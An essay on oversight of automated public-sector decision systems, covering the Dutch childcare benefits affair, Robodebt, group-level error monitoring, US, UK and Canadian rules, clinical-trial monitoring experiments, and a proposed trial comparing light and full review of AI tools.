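| Public records | A way to find out what software the office uses | What outsiders notice and staff have missed |

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From the mid-2000s until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over the childcare allowances they received. A small mistake, such as a missing document, could lead it to demand a whole year's allowance back, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, officials used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Much of the harm came from strict rules and the officials who applied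 them, since the model didn't set the debts.

The authority was warned years before the affair ended. In 2014, it stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childcare agency, and many of them objected. In March 2017, one of the authority's own lawyers advised managers to compensate parents. That August, the National Ombudsman reported that the authority had treated the families unfairly and also recommended compensation.

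The managers did not follow their lawyer's advice, and the Ombudsman had no power to enforce a recommendation. Appeals didn't help much either, because the country's highest general administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. An official who looked only at how often parents won appeals would have seen little wrong. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

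### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on simple arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for the other half. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would therefore treat her as having failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits, and she would have to prove otherwise, possibly with payslips from years before. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year.

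Government lawyers doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. Complaints rose sharply in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt.

The department accepted these losses one at a time and kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal's first tier did not publish its rulings, and the department did not appeal to the second tier, where a ruling would have been public. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman mostly asked for clearer letters and better support, and did not call for an end to averaging. The government conceded only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021, a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

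*Legal Audit of AI in the Public Sector* gives Robodebt 2 out of 4 for citizens' ability to contest it, but 0 out of 4 for their knowledge of it. A right of appeal is of little use to people who don't know how the office calculated their debt.

Authorities should sort the appeals they lose by the reason for losing. A ruling that the method is unlawful may affect every case, unlike one that corrects a single person's payslip, so it should go within days to someone who can stop the system, even if it is the only such ruling.

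### When one group's error rate triples

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a month, and 500 of them come from blind or partially sighted people who use a large-print form. The office's software wrongly refuses 4% of claims from this group and 4% of claims from everyone else. An update then makes the software misread the large-print form.

| Claimants | Claims | Errors before | Errors after | Error rate after |
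|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 9,500 | 380 | 380 | 4% |
| Large-print form | 500 | 20 | 60 | 12% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 440 | 4.4% |

Overall accuracy falls from 96% to 95.6%, which could look like ordinary variation, but the share of claimants with poor sight who are wrongly refused rises from one in 25 to one in eight.

A general random check would probably miss this. In a sample of 200 claims, only about ten would be on the large-print form, with a 28% chance that none of those ten contained an error. If staff instead read 100 large-print claims, they would find about 12 errors where they used to find four. The office should therefore sample small groups separately, even though this means reading more of their claims than a proportional sample would include.

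Monitoring many groups creates false alarms. If an office runs independent tests on 20 groups and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. After a first alarm, the office should take a larger sample from that group, but should pause the software immediately only if the possible harm is severe. Most groups are also harder to identify than people who use a particular form.

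### UK accuracy floors and pause triggers

CDDO sets a minimum overall accuracy and a maximum accuracy gap between protected groups. Its routes for redress become more formal at higher consequence levels.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Largest gap between groups, in percentage points | 15 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Redress | Email | Help channel | Defined appeal | Statutory appeal and ombudsman |

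After the update, the office's software still meets the accuracy minimum at every level. The eight-point gap is too large for R3 and R4, so a service at either level would have to pause, but one at R2 could continue.

The gap limit is weaker when errors are rare. If both groups had started with an error rate of 2% and the rate for large-print claims had risen to 6%, the gap would be only four points. An R3 service could keep running even though blind claimants faced three times the error rate of everyone else. A limit on the ratio between error rates would catch this if the office had enough cases to measure it.

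CDDO also lists events that should make a service pause. One is a gap between groups that widens over two monitoring cycles. With three-month cycles, this trigger could take six months to apply, and a gap that jumped once and then stayed the same might never meet this test. Other triggers include a safeguarding incident, any unresolved privacy or equality finding rated above "low", and missed deadlines in more than 5% of redress cases.

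The redress trigger might have helped Dutch parents whose objections went unanswered for months, but it measures only whether replies arrive on time. A service that wrongly rejected every appeal would not set it off if it met the deadline, so the list also needs a trigger based on how many appeals succeed and why.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals are useful because they come from people who know their own circumstances, and because a second official or a judge examines the case. But the number of appeals, like the number of complaints, also depends on how easy it is to file one.

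Suppose people who are wrongly refused appeal 30% of the time if they used the standard form, but only 5% of the time if they used the large-print form, because the refusal letter is in small type. For simplicity, assume nobody appeals a correct decision.

| Claimants | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | 380 | 114 | 12 |
| Large-print form | 60 | 3 | 6 |

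The group with three times the error rate has half the appeal rate, so an office that directed its checks to where appeals were most common would focus on the group with fewer errors. Appeals can also rise for a good reason, such as a simpler form, so managers shouldn't treat every increase as a failure or reward staff for keeping the number low.

The share of appeals that succeed is also a biased estimate of the share of refusals that were wrong, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If an office refuses 2,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 60 win, then at least 3% of the refusals were wrong, but not necessarily 60%, assuming the appeal decisions are right.

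The office can get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed against. If it reads 190 of the other 1,900 and finds 19 wrong, about 190 of the 1,900 are probably wrong. Adding the 60 successful appeals gives about 250 wrong refusals, or 12.5%. Appeals revealed fewer than a quarter of these. The reviewers need to be independent and willing to question the rule itself. If they apply the same mistaken rule as the original officials, as the Dutch court did for years, they will confirm the mistake.

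Offices should also count cases they settle before a hearing. Otherwise, an office that withdraws every decision it expects to lose can report an excellent record in court while repeating the same mistake.

### The "principal basis" test in the United States

The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes decisions about access to benefits, housing and jobs. AI can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision.

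The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding claims for critical benefits and detecting benefit fraud. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the system's output isn't a principal basis for the decision. It must then publish a summary of its reasons as far as the law allows.

High-impact uses must follow seven minimum practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
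|---|---|
| Testing | Test before launch under conditions that reflect real use |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and possible harms, with a review by someone in the agency who didn't work on the system |
| Monitoring | Look for harm and for changes in the system or its use |
| Training | Teach staff to interpret the output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe |
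| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and certify every year that it is still justified. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.

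Whether a tool meets the "principal basis" test can be disputed. A benefits office could say that its triage tool only orders the queue and that the caseworker's assessment decides each claim. The office could check this by giving the same claims to two groups of caseworkers and showing the tool's output to only one group. If the group that sees the output refuses many more of the claims the tool marks as doubtful than the other group does, the output is influencing decisions, even if the office's procedures leave them to the caseworker.

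In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found that the newer OMB memo kept most of the 2024 memo's structure but no longer requires agencies to notify people harmed by AI-enabled decisions or to let people opt out of such decisions. As a result, a person may have a right to appeal without learning that AI was involved. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo, but anyone can confirm the omissions by comparing the texts.

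### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from 28 agencies that the news site contacted about the April deadline.

| Agency | What FedScoop found |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
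| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said safeguards were in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
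| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and did not reply |

The reclassifications may be correct, since an office assistant such as Copilot often does not affect anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system removes all seven duties at once, so an outsider should check some of the published reasons.

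Homeland Security's silence is more worrying because the department uses a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during law enforcement operations. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year, and the earlier memo had set similar requirements in March 2024.

Most agencies didn't mention waivers. FedScoop describes one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies found the practices manageable, or that reclassifying a system was easier than justifying an exception.

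These findings come mostly from what agencies published about themselves. An agency may monitor its systems without publishing an inventory, or complete an inventory entry for a system whose monitoring doesn't work.

### Canada's questionnaire and four levels

Canada uses a score instead of a definition. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The risk score, as a percentage, determines the impact level, and a new level starts roughly every 25 percentage points. The department must complete the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, then publish the final result.

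The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the requirements for each level. The table uses the 2023 text, which the government has since amended.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review, or a specification in a peer-reviewed journal | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Final decision | Can be automatic | Can be automatic | A person | A person |
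| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duties that apply at every level include testing for bias, monitoring outcomes on a schedule and telling people how to challenge a decision. At the lowest level, a department can publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person concerned.

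One weakness of the scoring is that good safeguards in other areas can remove one of the most important safeguards, the requirement that a person make the final decision. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points scores 53%, which puts it at Level III. With the deduction, it scores 45% and drops to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

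Under the tool's instructions, departments also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. On the risk questions, ignorance can therefore lower the impact level. Srivastava's rule, which treats an unknown danger as a real one, is safer and gives departments a reason to find out.

Canada's directive nevertheless covers more systems than the American memo, M-25-21. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that either make or support administrative decisions, so a department doesn't have to decide whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. It also covers systems built on fixed rules. The memo excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so an American copy of Robodebt would probably fall outside it. Public authorities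 should classify systems by their effects on people, because even a simple formula can create a false debt.

### Which rules are binding

| Rules | Who must follow them | Consequence of breaking them |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies, with exceptions for national security and intelligence | The agency must stop the non-compliant use |
| Canada's directive | Most federal institutions, but not bodies such as the Auditor General | The Treasury Board can impose sanctions |
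| CDDO's model | Nobody, as a matter of law | The model calls for a pause, but creates no legal penalty |

The American memo binds agencies but creates no rights for the public. A person who has lost a benefit would need another law to challenge the decision in court, such as one on discrimination or fair procedure. In Britain, the official *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes itself as a starting point, but tells teams to consider human rights, equality and data protection laws, which do bind them.

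Evidence of compliance in Canada is also limited. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, which preceded the 2023 changes, listed periodic review, peer review and the timing of published assessments among the challenges and risks. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) is an independent audit, but it covers a provincial government, and the directive applies only to federal institutions.

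Auditors could learn more by following individual cases than by counting completed forms. They could choose refused claims at random from each high-impact system and ask the department for the reasons it gave, the result of any appeal, and the error rate for people in similar circumstances. They could then look for an appeal that exposed a fault in the method and check whether the department had also corrected the other cases it affected.

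## Tests of risk-proportionate monitoring

Risk-proportionate monitoring assumes that an organisation can check its lower-risk activities less without losing much safety. The closest experimental tests of this assumption come from medicine, where researchers have compared lighter and heavier monitoring of clinical trials.

### Four experiments in clinical trials

A large clinical trial runs at many hospitals and clinics, called sites. The trial's sponsor sends monitors to check that patients were eligible and gave proper consent, and that staff reported serious side effects. Traditionally, monitors also compared every figure in the trial's records with the patient's medical notes. Klatte, in a doctoral thesis on trial monitoring, cites an estimate that this can cost up to a quarter of a sponsor's trial budget.

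*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes ADAMON, a German study. Klatte gives the results of OPTIMON, a similar French study. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports on TEMPER, which tested whether warning signs can identify which sites monitors should visit. *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial* (Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues, 2020) examines yearly site visits within START, an HIV trial.

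| | ADAMON | OPTIMON | TEMPER | START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | Checks matched to risk; full checks | Checks matched to risk; full checks | Visits to sites with warning signs; visits to similar sites without them | Central and local checks; the same plus a yearly visit |
| Sample | 213 sites in 11 trials; 1,618 patients audited | 83 sites in 22 studies; 759 patients analysed | 42 matched pairs of visits in 3 cancer trials | 196 sites; 4,371 patients |
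| Outcome | Patients with a major breach of the rules that monitoring hadn't fixed | The same, in fewer areas | Visits that found a new major or critical problem | Patients with a major problem that monitoring found |
| Result | 59% with lighter checks, 64% with full | 40% with lighter checks, 34% with full | 88% with warning signs, 81% without | 3.8% without visits, 6.4% with |
| Cost | Full checks took 2.7 times as long on site | Full checks cost 2.7 to 3.4 times as much | Not reported | Visits cost over $2 million |

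All but TEMPER assigned sites at random. In ADAMON's low-risk trials, monitors visited each site under lighter monitoring once and checked the key data of at least a fifth of its patients. In intermediate-risk trials, they visited sites with noticeable problems at least three times a year and sites without them at least once a year. Auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring a site had received then looked for remaining breaches. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the two approaches did almost equally well.

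ADAMON's main outcome counted late and missing reports of serious adverse events as the same kind of breach, but the breakdown is less reassuring. Staff had never reported the event in 50 of 162 such breaches under lighter monitoring (31%), compared with 23 of 128 under full monitoring (18%). The study wasn't designed to test this difference, and cases from the same site aren't independent, but it suggests that full monitoring got some events reported that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

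The START figures should be interpreted differently because nobody audited the sites afterwards. The higher percentage with visits probably means that visitors found problems that went unnoticed elsewhere. For example, 12 patients who should not have been in the trial were found in the group with visits, compared with one in the group without. The visits cost just over $2 million, or about $37,000 for each extra patient found to have a problem. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to the trial.

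TEMPER's warning signs worked poorly, since most visits found something wrong whether or not the site had set one off. Many of the problems concerned paperwork for renewing patients' consent. Without those, 86% of visits to sites that had set off warning signs found problems, compared with 60% of other visits, a much clearer difference. Slow answers to questions about data, departures from the trial's protocol and a general concern among staff were the only signs with even modest predictive value. Other common ones, such as late forms, did not clearly help. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015), a smaller study, had better results with statistical checks on the trial's data. Visitors found problems at 11 of the 12 sites that the checks picked out and at two of nine others.

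### Why finding no difference is not enough

A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small. TEMPER's seven-point difference in the share of visits that found a problem was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, ranging from 8 points lower at the sites with warning signs to 22 points higher. This result does not show that the two groups of sites were equally safe.

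In a non-inferiority study, the burden of proof is on the lighter method. Before the study starts, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they will accept. They can call the lighter method non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

ADAMON set its non-inferiority margin at 0.60 on the log-odds scale, equivalent to a breach rate rising from 7% to 12%. The estimated effect of lighter monitoring was −0.04, with an interval from −0.40 to 0.33, so lighter monitoring met the test. OPTIMON allowed a relative difference of 11%. Its estimate was 8% in favour of full checks, but the upper limit was 22%, so lighter monitoring did not meet the test. This doesn't prove lighter monitoring was worse, because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. TEMPER and START were not designed as non-inferiority studies.

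The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, and it can turn out looser than planned. Brosteanu and colleagues expected breaches in 5% to 10% of patients and found them in 62%. If half of patients have a breach, a margin of 0.60 allows a rise to 65%. ADAMON's result was tighter, ruling out a worsening of more than about eight percentage points.

Lighter monitoring can also appear no worse than full monitoring because full monitoring achieves little. ADAMON had no unmonitored group. Breaches should have been rarer among patients who joined a site later if monitoring had taught staff to avoid them, but they weren't. Monitors did get many existing consent problems fixed. But much of what they and the auditors recorded had little to do with injury to patients. Of 292 breaches involving consent, 180 concerned the date beside a signature. None of the four studies used harm to patients as its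 main outcome, so they can't show directly whether lighter monitoring is as safe.

### What the Cochrane review concluded

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined the results of ADAMON and OPTIMON in its December 2021 review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*. The risk ratio was 1.03, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.33, so lighter monitoring could leave a fifth fewer patients with a serious breach, or a third more. The reviewers were moderately certain that lighter monitoring is not inferior. This seems generous, since an agency that could accept only 10% more breaches would learn little from that interval. The full review, reproduced in Klatte's thesis, adds that formal proof of non-inferiority would need more studies.

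The reviewers also had moderate certainty that monitoring without site visits misses a few major problems. They had low certainty about warning signs and about the savings from lighter monitoring. Cochrane was still presenting the 2021 version of the review in June 2026. A later guideline on trial protocols, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, describes central statistical monitoring as having stronger evidence than some other kinds of monitoring, because this method has improved several measures of data quality.

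### How far the results carry over to AI

The finding about sampling probably carries over best to AI tools. Monitors in ADAMON found problems in 62% of the patients they checked under full monitoring and 64% under lighter monitoring, so checking a sample found problems at about the same rate as checking everyone. A sample of an AI tool's outputs should also reveal common faults, but it won't reveal rare ones, however the organisation labels the tool.

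A trial's protocol changes slowly, so ADAMON could reassess each site once a year. If a supplier replaces an AI model every month, a rating of "no noticeable problems" may be out of date within weeks. Auditors in ADAMON also examined about ten patients per site, whereas a benefits agency may use a tool to decide 10,000 cases a day. A rise of one percentage point in the error rate would have been far too small for ADAMON to detect, but it would harm 100 more people a day at that agency.

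AI systems can also fail together, which hospitals rarely do. A nurse in Leipzig who misunderstands the rules doesn't make staff in Cologne misunderstand them. If 213 offices used the same model and it failed everywhere after an update, a study of those offices would have closer to one independent observation than 213.

The savings may be smaller as well, because people can read an AI system's logs without travelling. Lighter checks can also create other work. Klatte describes a French study, MONITORING, in which staff verified only the most important data in six trials. This saved €5,841 on monitoring but added €8,922 for later queries about errors, so the lighter method cost more overall.

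ADAMON supports only the half of the proportionality principle that calls for checking less where risk is lower. It excluded the highest-risk trials because lighter monitoring there differed little from full monitoring, so its results don't show that extra checks on dangerous systems prevent harm.

The number of problems that added checks find is a poor measure of their value. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies at one institution and found fewer problems in those with a high risk rating, probably because closer regulation had led to better planning.

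### What nobody has measured for AI

There is much less direct evidence on AI. The accounts of US agencies' compliance, nuclear oversight and hospital monitoring don't make up for this, because none compares the harm under tiered checks with the harm when the same effort is divided differently.

Counting AI incidents before and after an organisation introduces risk tiers would be misleading by itself. As in START, closer checking can make the recorded number rise even if the true number falls. A better test would use the same independent audit before and after the change, and preferably compare the results with those of a similar organisation that had not changed its rules.

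Srivastava's validation plan for R-BED contains seven hypotheses and seven studies to test them. Nobody has run any of the studies.

| What to measure | Compared with |
|---|---|
| How often reviewers agree about a system's evidence and consequences | Agreement by chance |
| How often the method exposes the gap behind a past incident | An unstructured review |
| Failures that independent testers find | The team's own assessment |
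| How well a safeguard should contain failures, according to tests | How well it does so in use |
| The cost of keeping the records, and whether they change a decision | A cost the team finds acceptable |
| Which decisions the rules block | Experts' judgement of the same decisions |
| Harm avoided by risk-based monitoring on a fixed budget | Equal monitoring, or monitoring of the most frequent failures |

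The last row is the direct test of proportionality, but it depends on the first. Srivastava expects risk-based monitoring to do better only where people classify consequences reliably and the worst failures are not the most frequent. Agreement above chance is weak evidence of reliability. If half of all systems are high-consequence, two reviewers who guess will agree 50% of the time, so reviewers who agree 60% of the time beat chance but still classify four systems in ten differently. OPTIMON's researchers tested whether their risk scale was valid and reproducible before the main study, and AI researchers should do the same.

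Srivastava also expects risk-based monitoring to do the same or worse in some settings. Researchers should name those settings before they see any results, because otherwise they could explain away an unfavourable result.

### A comparison that public bodies could run

Several councils and hospital trusts could test light review on tools at R1 and R2, the two lower UK levels. They could pool 310 tools, such as meeting summarisers and drafting assistants, and randomly assign each to full or light review for six months. Under full review, staff would read 30 random outputs a week. Under light review, they would read six, and more only if a complaint or a change of use warranted it. Every tool would keep a named owner, a complaints address and an off switch. The organisers should randomise separately among tools that share a model, so that a bad update affects both groups about equally.

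In the sixth month, auditors examine 20 random outputs from each tool without knowing which review the tool received. The main outcome is the share of outputs with an uncorrected major error. The organisers define "major" in advance, for instance as an error that would mislead somebody who acted on the output.

Suppose they expect a rate of 5% under full review and will accept no more than 8% under light review, a margin of three percentage points. For an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority if the true rates are equal, with a two-sided 95% interval, the number of independent outputs in each group is about

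(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03² ≈ 830.

Outputs from one tool resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. ADAMON's planners assumed a correlation between 0.033 and 0.09 within a site. At 0.09, with 20 outputs per tool, the organisers must multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.09, or 2.71. That requires about 2,250 outputs from 113 tools in each group, or 226 altogether. Auditors in ADAMON reached only 156 of 213 sites, mostly because the others recruited few patients or none. If public bodies lose tools at the same rate, they need to start with about 310. Tools that share a model may be more alike than this calculation assumes, so a small pilot should measure the correlation first.

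Two auditors would need about 750 hours in total to examine all the outputs independently, at five minutes per output. Full review would take longer, about 10,000 staff hours over six months, and few councils could pay for it on their own.

The organisers should also plant known errors in the outputs that reviewers read, but not in those sent to users. If staff under full review miss most of these errors, equal results from the two kinds of review would show only that neither works. The time staff take to catch the planted errors would be a useful second outcome.

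Even this study would be too small to justify light review of an R4 system. If auditors found no severe errors in 2,260 outputs, they could conclude at best that the severe error rate is below about 1 in 750, and even that conclusion would be weaker because outputs from the same tool are similar. For dangerous systems, researchers would do better to plant faults in realistic drills and compare how often each monitoring method stops them before they could cause harm.
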